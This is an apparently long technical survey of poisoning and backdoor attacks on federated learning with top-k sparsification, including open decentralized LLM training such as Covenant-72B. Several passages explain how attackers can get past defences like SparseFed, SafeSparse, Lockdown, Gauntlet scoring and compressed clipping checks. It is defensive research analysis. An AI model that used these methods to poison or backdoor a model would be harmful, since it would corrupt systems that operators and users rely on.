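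Their defence, TrojanDam, keeps rarely used parameters active, whereas SparseFed leaves them unchanged. Before each round, the server trains part of the model on unrelated pictures with random labels. Honest clients then update the affected parameters too, which can cancel a backdoor there. The two defences may be hard to combine, because top-k selection works best when most coordinates are close to zero. When Dai and colleagues mixed unrelated pictures into ordinary training, the number of near-zero coordinates in the gradient fell by more than half.

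Other new defences stop Neurotoxin by comparing clients. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.24% to 0.93% when clients had similar data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers in which clients' updates differ most, and replaces those layers in suspicious updates with an honest client's version. With dissimilar clients, this limited Neurotoxin's attack accuracy to 2.06% on CIFAR-10 and 0.31% on CIFAR-100, but lowered test accuracy by about three percentage points. Under FedGrad, an older defence that compares gradients in the final layer, attack accuracy exceeded 99% on both datasets.

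FedSurrogate was built for settings more like a group of hospitals than a network of phones. In the tests, all 20 clients took part in every round. The server keeps a running score for each client, and the method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Abacha and colleagues compared it with seven other defences, but not with server-side top-k selection.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that a server needs two kinds of defence. Clipping and outlier detection work against updates that differ greatly from honest ones, while retraining the model on a small clean dataset removes weaker backdoors. An attacker who knows that the server uses only one kind can choose an update size that this defence handles badly. With clipping alone, one malicious client in 20 achieved 90.5% attack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best combinations of the two kinds withstood every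 attack the researchers tried, even when the attacker knew the honest updates and the defence's settings, but the server needed its own clean data. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 defences and ran seven of them, but server-side top-k selection was not among the 13.

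## Simulated attacks when each client selects its own coordinates

Client-side selection reduces the size of each upload, but it can give attackers more influence. The server receives most coordinates from only a few clients, so even a small group of attackers can be the majority on a particular coordinate. In simulations by Panda and colleagues, server-side selection made targeted attacks much less successful than clipping alone did.

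### When only a few clients send a coordinate

Suppose 2 of 100 clients are malicious and the server clips every update to a maximum length of 5. Three honest clients send 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one coordinate, and the other 95 leave it out because it is not among their largest. Each attacker uses its full permitted length on this coordinate by sending −5. The attackers are 2% of all clients but 40% of those that sent this coordinate. The result depends on how the server treats the 95 absent values.

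| Rule | Result without the attackers | Result with the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the sum by the number of senders | 0.3 | −1.82 |
| Divide the sum by the number of clients | 0.009 | −0.091 |
| Median of the values sent | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Median with absent values as zero | 0 | 0 |

The attackers reverse the direction of the change under both averages, but the change is 20 times larger when the sum is divided by the five senders instead of all 100 clients. With division by 100, the attackers contribute −0.1, the same as if every client sent a full update. They still benefit from sparsification, because the small values that the other 95 clients left out might have offset part of the attack. With error memory, clients send those values later, but only if they take part again.

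Dividing by the number of senders also undermines clipping. If both attackers choose coordinates that nobody else sends, the server averages only their two values and applies the result in full, so they can move the model by a distance of 5 in one round instead of 0.1. Such coordinates are easy to find at low density. If 98 honest clients each choose 1% of the coordinates independently, about 37% of all coordinates have no honest sender and another 37% have only one. Two attackers who choose the same coordinates would outnumber the honest senders on any of these, so taking the median of the sent values would not stop them either.

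If absent values count as zero, the median is very hard to attack but almost always zero, as it was when clients sent random coordinates. Of the four rules, dividing by all clients is the safest one that still lets the model learn, although the model learns slowly from coordinates that matter to few clients. In the example, this rule shrinks the honest average from 0.3 to 0.009. A shared mask removes the need to choose between these rules, because every honest client sends the same coordinates.

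### A bound on the damage

*Sparsification Under Siege* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a server that divides the sum for each parameter by the number of clients that sent it. The clients select small groups of parameters instead of single coordinates, and send the new parameter values instead of the changes. Dividing by all clients would therefore shrink the parameters themselves towards zero, unless the server used the old values for the parameters a client didn't send.

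Let f be the malicious share of the clients that sent a given group, and suppose every malicious value for that group lies within a distance ε of the honest average. The squared distance between the attacked model and the honest one is then at most

ε² × (f₁² + f₂² + … + f_P²),

where P is the number of groups. The proof takes only a few lines. The error in each group is the sum of the attackers' deviations divided by the number of senders, so its length is at most fε. Squaring these errors and adding them up gives the bound, and attackers reach it if they all deviate by ε in the same direction.

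In the example with 100 clients, f² for the contested coordinate rises from 0.0004 to 0.16, a factor of 400. The total damage grows by a smaller factor because attackers who respect the density limit can reach only 1% of the groups. If both attackers send the same groups and honest clients choose independently, the sum in the bound is about 15 times as large as with full updates. The theorem does not cover the most dangerous case, in which no honest client sends a group, because there is then no honest average to compare with.

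### Tests with 40% malicious clients

Jin and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. From the tenth round, eight of them were malicious. Every client sent half of its parameters, a density of 0.5. The four attacks were training on swapped labels, sending random noise, reversing the direction of the honest update, and greatly enlarging the attackers' own updates.

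Plain averaging failed badly when attackers reversed or enlarged updates. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum rates best, worked in some tests on CIFAR-10 but failed badly under the same two attacks on CIFAR-100. Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to sparsification. Two honest updates that share no coordinates are perpendicular, so a rule such as Krum measures a large distance between them even if the full updates were similar.

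The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it, because the comparison includes no runs with full updates. With 40% malicious clients, some of these defences would probably fail even with full updates. The trimmed mean removed only the highest and lowest 10% of values, two at each end, but there were eight attackers. In *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, where clients sent full updates and 25% were malicious, Multi-Krum fell to 48.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one attack and the trimmed mean to 49.7% under another.

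The theorem predicts little extra damage at a density of 0.5. If all eight attackers send the same half of the groups and the twelve honest clients choose independently, the average malicious share on those groups rises from 40% to about 58%. But the attackers send nothing for the other half, so f² averaged over all groups is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for full updates. The extra damage should be much greater with few attackers, many clients and a density near 1%, the same conditions in which top-k selection saves the most bandwidth.

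The experiments show that sparse training can fail under heavy attack. None of the four attacks deliberately targets coordinates that few honest clients send, so the experiments do not measure how much an attacker gains by outnumbering honest clients on those coordinates.

### SafeSparse: filtering by overlap and sign

As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose SafeSparse, in which the server filters clients before averaging.

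1. For every pair of clients, it divides the number of groups both sent by the number that at least one of them sent. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. A client's score is its average similarity to all the others.
2. It excludes clients whose score is below β times the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. The default β is 0.6.
3. It compares the signs of the remaining clients' changes on the groups they share, and looks for clusters of clients with similar signs.
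4. It excludes the clients in these clusters, on the assumption that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do.
5. It averages the rest, dividing each group by its senders' total weight.

The SafeSparse paper reports that its method recovers up to 25.7% in accuracy, presumably percentage points, under coordinated attack. When clients held different data, the method reached about 65% to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the four attacks. These figures are noisy, since results for the same default settings differ by up to five points between two of the paper's tables.

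The clustering step seems to provide most of the protection, and its effect depends on the number of attackers. A parameter γ sets the minimum cluster size as a share of all clients. On CIFAR-10 with noise attacks, accuracy was 72.5% at γ = 0.40 but only 13.1% at γ = 0.45. With 20 clients, those settings require clusters of at least eight and nine clients. The eight attackers were too few to form a cluster at the higher setting, so the server kept them. The default of 0.2 requires four clients, so three attackers could escape in the same way. Jin and colleagues tested four, six and eight attackers, so their experiments would not have revealed this weakness.

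The overlap filter probably had very little effect in these tests. At the default β, the server excludes the lowest-scoring client only if its score is less than 43% of the highest. Two clients that each choose half of the groups at random have an average similarity of one third, so even a client that chose at random would pass unless another client scored above 0.78. Setting β to 0.2, which makes the filter almost inactive, lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points and raised it slightly on CIFAR-100, but both differences are within the noise.

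The density also helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the paper, which says in its introduction that honest clients' selections "barely overlap" but reports significant overlap when describing the filter. Even clients that choose coordinates at random share half of their selections at a density of 50%, but only one in a hundred at 1%. At that lower density, the filter could exclude the wrong clients.

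The theorem's warning about coordinated choices applies if, for example, eight attackers among 20 clients all send the same 1% of the groups. Each attacker has a similarity of 1 with the other seven, which gives it a score of about 0.37. If the honest clients have a similarity of 0.1 with one another and almost none with the attackers, they score about 0.06. The threshold is 0.13, so the server excludes all twelve honest clients and keeps the attackers. The clustering step might then remove the attackers too, but no honest update would be left to average. The honest clients would pass the threshold only if each pair of them shared more than about 43% of their selections.

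Even without an attack on the filter, an honest client with unusual data could score too low to pass. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a high β excludes honest clients. When attackers enlarged their updates on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 52.8% when clients had different data, but only from 74.0% to 70.2% when they had similar data. The larger loss with different data suggests that the filter removed clients whose data the model needed.

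The tests covered densities from 0.4 to 0.6, and detection became less stable towards the lower end of that range. The convergence theorem for SafeSparse gives another reason for caution at low densities, because its error floor contains the factor (1 − α) / α², where α is the density. This factor rises from 2 at a density of 0.5 to 9,900 at 0.01. SafeSparse also needs each client's selected coordinates and signs, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. The tests used only 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, so they provide little evidence about cross-device training.

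### Recommendation systems

In some systems, updates are sparse even without compression. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied one such system, the federated recommender, in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*. Each user is a client, and the shared model stores a short vector of numbers for every film or game. A user who has never played a game contributes nothing to its vector. If the server counts these missing contributions as zeros, the median is zero for nearly every game.

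Zhang and colleagues therefore apply each robust rule separately to every item, using only the users who contributed to it. This lets the model learn about unpopular items, but those items have very few honest contributors. In the Steam dataset, which has 3,753 users and 5,134 games, 97% of the games have fewer than 200 recorded interactions, and the average game has about 22. If 5% of accounts are malicious, 197 attackers can contribute to every game and outnumber the honest users of nearly all of them. Creating that many accounts may be easy on a service with open registration.

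In the strongest version of Spattack, the attackers know all the honest gradients and send values in the opposite direction for every item. To test recommendations, the researchers kept a game that each Steam user had played out of training, then compared its ranking with those of 100 random games. The table gives the share of users for whom the played game ranked in the top ten. Random ranking would give about 10%.

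| Rule applied to each game | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 12.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Clipping | 13.2% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| Median | 23.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 25.0% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Krum | 21.2% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

Plain averaging reached 69.3% without an attack. The robust rules helped somewhat at 1%, but at 3% the results were worse than random. When attackers are the majority for an item, the median returns a malicious value.

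Clipping was a much better defence than the median on MovieLens-1M, a film dataset with about 270 ratings per film. With 3% malicious clients, the hit rate was 43.1% with clipping and 8.4% with the median. Clipping limits the size of each contribution even when attackers are the majority of the clients sending a coordinate, so it can help where the median fails. But it did not help on Steam, and with 5% malicious clients, the hit rate with clipping on MovieLens fell to 21.0%.

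An account that contributes to all 5,134 games would be conspicuous, so another version of the attack limits each malicious account to as many items as the most active honest user. With median aggregation on Steam, this version lowered the hit rate by 9% when 1% of accounts were malicious and by 90% when 5% were. Attackers who know nothing about honest gradients can send the same random noise from every account. On the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, also with median aggregation, this attack lowered the hit rate by 6% when 5% of accounts were malicious and by 94% when 10% were.

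These results confirm that local majorities can defeat a robust rule when updates are very sparse. They apply only partly to top-k selection, because a client that drops a coordinate has computed its value and found it smaller than the ones it kept, while a user who has never played a game has no information about it. The server can therefore reasonably approximate the missing value as zero, which gives attackers less power than ignoring it would.

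### LASA: selection before filtering

Some defences use sparsity to make malicious updates easier to detect or remove. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* proposes LASA, in which clients upload full updates and the server applies top-k selection to each one separately. This does not reduce the amount clients upload, and the server needs access to every client's update.

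After selection, LASA checks each layer of the network separately. For every client, it measures the length of that layer's update and the share of the update's remaining coordinates that are positive. If either figure is too far from the median across clients, the server leaves that client out of the average for that layer but can still use its updates to other layers.

With 25% malicious clients, LASA averaged 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across eight untargeted attacks, close to the 89.7% that plain averaging reached without an attack. Sparsification contributed very little to this result. In six tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, average accuracy was 71.4% with sparsification alone, 86.16% with LASA's two filters alone and 86.29% with all three.

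Such a small benefit is unsurprising at a density of 70%. LASA's theorem ties the gain in robustness to the share of an update's squared length that selection removes. Even if the coordinates were normally distributed, the largest 70% would keep 98.5% of the squared length, so selection could hardly change the bound. A much lower density would remove more of the malicious updates but also more of the honest ones. The LASA results therefore support filtering layer by layer, but they provide almost no evidence about top-k selection as a defence.

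### Lockdown: a separate mask for each client

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) instead restricts which parameters each client may train. Each client has a mask covering a quarter of the model's parameters and changes only those. All clients start with the same mask. After each round, a client drops a few parameters with small weights from its mask, and before the next round it adds the same number with large gradients. The masks gradually adapt to each client's data.

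The server sums the updates and divides by the total number of clients, so attackers gain no extra weight on parameters that few others train. At the end of training, it deletes every parameter that fewer than half of the clients have in their masks. This is meant to remove backdoors, on the assumption that they use parameters honest clients do not need.

In the main tests, 4 of 40 clients were malicious and trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a small pattern. With different data on each client, Lockdown reduced attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.4% to 3.4%, while test accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.1%. Neurotoxin, the attack that avoids frequently updated coordinates, reached only 1.8% attack accuracy against Lockdown. Lockdown counters this attack directly by deleting the parameters that few clients use, whereas SparseFed only delays changes to them.

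Huang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against Lockdown. In one, the attackers keep the initial mask instead of adapting it. In the other, they know which parameters the server will keep at the end. The table gives attack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on Lockdown | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| Attackers keep the initial mask | 63.5% | 86.3% |
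| The same, with faster mask changes | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Attackers know the final mask | 44.7% | 86.3% |

Keeping the initial mask works because, at the default rate, at most a few per cent of an honest mask changes over the 200 rounds, so the initial mask is a good guess at the final one. Making the masks change a thousand times faster at the start stopped this attack and lowered test accuracy by at most about 1.4 points. No setting stopped attackers who knew the final mask. Huang and colleagues consider that knowledge hard to obtain because it requires access to the server's information or to other clients' masks.

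Deleting rarely used parameters can also harm honest clients whose data differ from most others'. Lockdown lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points when clients had similar data and by 3.7 points when their data differed most. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the deletion of benign parameters that too few clients shared.

Lockdown reduces traffic by a factor of four in both directions, not counting the data needed to identify which parameters are sent. Marking them with a mask of one bit per parameter would add about 12% to the upload. The saving is modest compared with top-k at 1%, but it applies to the version that resisted the attacks. Unlike in SafeSparse and LASA, the server in Lockdown does not inherently need to inspect individual updates. It could use the sum of the updates and the number of masks that contain each parameter, both of which secure aggregation can supply.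 However, clients would then have to send full-length vectors, which would eliminate the saving. Lockdown also needs clipping to handle attackers who enlarge their updates, and clipping is hard to enforce under secure aggregation.

### What compression reveals about an update

A server might also detect attackers by how compression changes their updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compresses each update, restores it and records five measurements, which together are called its footprint. These are the relative error, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the number of near-zero coordinates and the reduction in size.

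Top-k selection makes most of these measurements redundant. In the six-number example from the beginning, the two largest coordinates hold 98% of the squared length and the other four hold 2%. The relative error depends only on the 2% and the change in direction only on the 98%, so each can be calculated from the other because the shares always add up to 100%. The mean squared error adds only the update's length, and k practically fixes the number of zeros and the message size. The server therefore learns little more than how concentrated each update is, which an attacker could imitate by adjusting a few coordinates.

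Shome and Eiers simulated an attack on CIFAR-10 in which 9 of 25 clients were malicious. The attackers shifted each coordinate slightly but stayed within the normal range of honest values. With top-k at 1% density, the relative error and mean squared error separated malicious from honest updates by 3.3 and 3.7 units, where a unit reflects the typical spread among clients. With SZ2, a compressor that predicts each number and stores a rounded correction, all five measurements separated them, by 4.4 to 21.5 units. In this test, top-k thus left a usable signal, but a weaker one than SZ2 did, and the comparison covered only one attack.

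The signal would be harder to obtain in a system that uses top-k to reduce uploads. A server that receives only k coordinates cannot calculate what share of the original update they held, and selecting the top k again would return the same coordinates. Clients could report the share themselves, but a malicious client could lie. The server could select fewer than k of the coordinates it received, but that would measure only how concentrated the update is within those k.

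Shome and Eiers built their defence, CRAFT, on SZ2 instead. The server gives less weight to clients whose footprints differ from the majority's, then takes a weighted median. Across three datasets and six untargeted attacks, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the others. CRAFT requires the server to see each client's update separately, and it assumes that honest clients have similar data. As clients' data became less similar, the separation between honest and malicious footprints under one attack fell from about 7.0 to 4.0, but the attackers' total weight stayed below 1.3%.

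## Large training runs and deployed systems

Engineers have used top-k selection in full-scale training of language models over the internet, where it greatly reduces bandwidth use. In the best-documented of these runs, each participant selects its own coordinates, so the selection does little to protect the model from malicious participants. Training on phones is closest to the setting SparseFed was designed for, but Google's accounts of such training describe other methods.

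### SparseLoCo

The processors that train a language model in a data centre usually exchange gradients after every step. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

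In DiLoCo (2023), each worker trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The workers then average their changes and apply the average with momentum. This is a form of federated averaging, and each message is still as long as the model. SparseLoCo, first released in August 2025, shortens the messages with client-side selection. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a round as follows.

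1. Each worker takes between 15 and 250 steps on its own data and computes its update.
2. It multiplies its error memory by 0.95 and adds the update.
3. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 coordinates and selects the top k in each block.
4. It rounds the selected values to two bits, sends them with their positions, and keeps everything else in memory, including the rounding errors.
5. All workers add up the messages, divide by the number of workers and apply the result.

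Because of the factor of 0.95, a value that is never selected shrinks by half in about 14 rounds, whereas the basic version of the memory keeps everything.

The table compares methods on a model with 512 million parameters, trained by eight workers on 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The last column is message size times the number of messages; actual traffic also depends on how the workers are connected. DeMo is an older method that sends a compressed top-k message after every step.

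| Method | Density | Loss | One message | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

At 3.12% density, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending about 890 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times more data than SparseLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the error memory serves the same function as DiLoCo's momentum. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87. SparseLoCo also lost its advantage as the density approached 100%, where almost nothing stays in the memory.

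Choosing the largest coordinates mattered a great deal. When workers sent a random 3.12% of coordinates instead, the loss was 2.98. The SparseFed experiments included no such comparison, although this one measures accuracy, not protection against attackers.

A density of 1% to 3% was not always enough. With 100 steps between messages, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.96 at 3.12% density, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87, and needed 12.5% density to do better. With 15 steps between messages and 3.12% density, SparseLoCo's loss rose from 2.70 with eight workers to 2.77 with 32, while the loss from ordinary training stayed at 2.69. These results may not carry over to federated learning on phones, which involves thousands of clients per round. In the largest controlled comparison, 16 workers trained a model with 2 billion parameters. The loss was 2.36 with SparseLoCo at 6.25% density, 2.37 with DiLoCo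 and 2.34 with ordinary training.

A shared mask can also work for language models. In *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million and 500 million parameters on 32 processors in one supercomputer. Each processor chooses the mask for its own part of the model from a running average of gradients, and all processors use that mask in the next step. At a density of 1%, training the larger model took 43.3% less time, with a final loss close to that of ordinary training. The design assumes honest processors. A malicious one could choose which coordinates all the others send for its part of the model.

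### A 72-billion-parameter run open to anyone

The largest documented use of SparseLoCo is the training of Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The company Covenant AI began the training in September 2025, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round combined updates from at most 20 participants, and 16.9 on average.

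Peers sent 64 coordinates from each block of 4,096, a density of 1.6%. Each coordinate took two bits for the value and 12 for the position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, which matches the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Each message was still about 2 GB, because the uncompressed update would have been 288 GB.

Peers reportedly trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds communicating, on links limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because each peer has to download the messages of up to 19 others, about 37 GB, which would take ten minutes at that speed. Doing it in 70 seconds would require over 4 gigabits per second. Perhaps the limit was 500 megabytes per second, or applied to each of a peer's eight processors separately. If the stated speed is right, peers spent about a third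 of their time communicating instead of 5.5%. Sending full updates would still have been far too slow.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in data centres and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression, but it does show that training with top-k selection can produce a competent large model. The training run was still small by the standards of leading laboratories. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models.

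### What protects an open run

Covenant-72B relies on a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). A participant called a validator scores the peers, and the system pays each peer in cryptocurrency according to its score.

In each round, the validator picks a few peers at random and measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying each peer's update. Because single measurements are noisy, it ranks the peers and keeps a running rating for each. It also assigns every peer its own portion of the data. An honest update should lower the loss more on that portion than on other text, whereas a copied update should not. Quicker checks catch peers that submit late, use the wrong format or train from an outdated model. Only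 the updates of the best-rated peers enter the average.

The system also limits the size of each update. In the smaller run, it scaled all updates to the same length. In Covenant-72B, it scaled them relative to the median length, so that no peer could dominate by sending a very large update. This scaling has much the same effect as clipping, and it works because all peers train on similar text and honest updates have similar lengths.

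Top-k selection adds little protection here. A malicious peer chooses its own 64 coordinates in each block, and if the other 19 peers choose independently, it will be the only sender for about 74% of its coordinates. The server divides by the number of peers, which avoids the most dangerous mistake, dividing by the number of senders.

The scoring can miss harmful updates. In the smaller run, validators could score five peers per round, but each round combined 15 updates, so most updates probably entered the model without a loss score from that round. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a peer could build up a good rating and then send one harmful update, and that the scoring might never detect a malicious peer. A backdoor seems particularly hard to catch because the validator tests updates on ordinary text. An update that improves predictions on that text could score well even if it also plants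 a response to a rare phrase.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is thin. Lidin and colleagues write that equal scaling greatly reduced the influence of misbehaving peers, but they give no figures. Their controlled simulations of the rating system included a peer that fell three steps behind and one that processed extra data, but no attacker. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 had them accepted. The operators deliberately kept spare peers available and also rejected updates for ordinary faults, so the difference is not an estimate of the malicious share.

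Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, describes mostly mundane problems. Validators ran out of memory, which made peers lose synchronization, and some peers submitted at the wrong time. Peers also changed their software to process more data, which the reward system encourages.

Participation in the 2025 design is open, but participants still have to trust the validator with the largest financial stake, which supplies the list of accepted peers and the saved copies of the model. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the run, in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant AI's allegation that a co-founder of the network kept control over it.

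Other training runs over the internet split the model among peers, and each peer computes a few layers and passes on the results. An attacker can falsify these intermediate results, and no method of selecting update coordinates would catch this. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the results that peers exchange and reports F1 scores above 90%, which reflect both missed attackers and false accusations.

### Why these peers are unlike phones

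SparseLoCo's results depend on error memory, which stores what a peer leaves out of its updates so that it can send it later. Covenant-72B's peers could keep this memory. The number of tokens and the batch size imply that the run took roughly 5,500 rounds. At least 70 different peers contributed, so the average peer took part in at most about 1,300 rounds. A phone that takes part in only a few rounds would rarely get to send what it had left out.

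Each peer keeps a memory as large as the model, 72 billion numbers. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which were among the most powerful available when the run began, and moved the memory off the processors during training. Phones lack the space and processing power for this.

Sarfi and colleagues distinguish their work from federated learning because their workers all draw on similar data. If each client held five photographs of a single class, as in the SparseFed simulations, both the length scaling and the loss test could penalise honest clients. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence for client-side top-k in a small group of well-equipped participants, a setting closer to cross-silo than to cross-device training.

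### What phone systems use

Google has published the most detail about training on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that reach millions of devices and use a form of federated averaging. Secure aggregation can handle models with millions of parameters and thousands of phones per round, and Google has used it for Gboard language models and text selection on Android.

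Google also adds noise for differential privacy, which limits how much any one device can change the result. By 2024 it had trained more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with privacy budgets (ε) between 0.994 and 13.69. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, adding or removing one device can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 for the strongest of these guarantees and almost 900,000 for the weakest. In principle, the guarantee also limits a malicious device, but only if the device cannot avoid clipping. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of devices, and with ten devices a factor of 2.7 becomes about 20,000.

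Phones rarely return to training, partly because systems limit how often they can contribute. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limit of one contribution every 144 hours, under which a phone could take part about five times in 30 days.

Google does not describe using top-k selection in these systems, either to save bandwidth or to stop attackers. There also seems to be no published account of Apple or Meta using it in their phone systems. Google's researchers say that Meta's system lets phones upload at different times and combines their updates inside protected hardware. They also cite an Apple design in which several servers that must not collude combine the updates. Sarfi and colleagues call top-k one of the most efficient compression schemes in the literature, but that does not show that phone operators use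 it.

Two limitations of top-k may explain this. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the main obstacle to training larger models on phones had become computation and memory, which top-k doesn't reduce. Client-side selection also conflicts with ordinary secure aggregation, because clients send different positions.

Noise also makes server-side selection harder. Suppose the server adds equally strong noise to all 6.57 million coordinates of the ResNet9 average and then selects the top 50,000. Noise alone would push 50,000 coordinates beyond 2.7 standard deviations. Unless the honest clients' coordinates are well above that level, the server will mostly select noise.

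Google has since changed the system so that training runs on its servers instead of on phones. In the version that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, which already trains Gboard models, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Protected hardware on the server can decrypt the data only for training programs that Google has listed in a public log. Because phones send no updates, update compression such as top-k sparsification has no role in this version.

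After this change, a malicious phone can still upload doctored text, but it can no longer write an arbitrary update, because the server's program computes the update from the data. That program could also enforce clipping, compare individual updates or apply top-k to the average. Google does not report using these features, except that its privacy method normally includes clipping. They also depend on protected hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current hardware has known security limitations.

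### Clipping when the server sees only a sum

Where phones still send updates through secure aggregation, the server can select the top k coordinates of the sum, but it cannot run rules that compare clients' updates. It also cannot check that each phone has clipped its update, which SparseFed needs.

Panda and colleagues suggested cryptographic proofs of clipping but never built them, so their estimate of under 30 seconds per phone is weak evidence of how demanding the proofs would be to run on millions of different phones, many of them old. Each proof would also have to finish before the round closes, and slow phones already drop out.

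*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) replaces client proofs with secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate with hidden numbers that neither can read alone. The method sets the clipping limit at the median length of the clients' updates, but clips updates it classifies as malicious to the smallest length.

Measuring the exact length of every update would take one hidden multiplication for each coordinate of each client's update. With 100 clients and the ResNet9, that is 657 million multiplications per round, each far slower than an ordinary one. The framework first compresses every update into a vector with far fewer entries but approximately the same length. If each compressed vector had 1,000 entries, the measurement would take 100,000 multiplications.

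Any fixed linear compression from millions of numbers to thousands maps many long vectors to zero. An attacker who knew the compression rule in advance could send an enormous update that compresses to zero and so appears to have no length. The system should therefore choose the rule at random after clients have committed to their updates.

### How many clients are malicious

Most attack simulations use a far larger share of malicious clients than an operator training on phones is likely to face. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically make at most about 0.1% of phones train on poisoned data and at most about 0.01% send arbitrary updates. The second limit is lower because sending arbitrary updates requires control of the phone's software. They concluded that, within these limits, simple defences that need little computation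 were enough against untargeted attacks. They based the limits on judgements about what attackers can afford rather than on counts of real attackers.

If 0.01% of ten million phones are malicious, that is still 1,000 phones. If the server draws 1,000 phones per round, a malicious one will appear in about one round in ten, or about 200 times in 2,000 rounds. The SparseFed simulations on CIFAR-10 assumed that 2% of clients were malicious, 200 times that share, and several later tests used 20% to 40%.

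At such low shares, both parts of SparseFed severely restrict an attacker. With updates clipped to length 5, one attacker among 1,000 clients can shift the average by at most 0.005. If the selection threshold is 0.01, the attacker cannot force even one unused coordinate into the model in that round, though error memory could let repeated contributions build up. Clipping alone may be enough here, so selection may add little protection.

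The server still has to enforce the clipping limit. In the SparseFed simulations, malicious clients making up 0.1% of the total were enough for a targeted attack on an undefended model.

Each malicious peer makes up a much larger share of an open language-model run. One malicious peer among 20 is 5% of the total, and two colluding peers are 10%. The main barrier to attackers is the price of the hardware. Gauntlet also pays disproportionately more to high-scoring peers, so splitting hardware across several weak peers earns less than running one strong peer. This discourages splitting for profit, but it would not deter an attacker willing to lose money.
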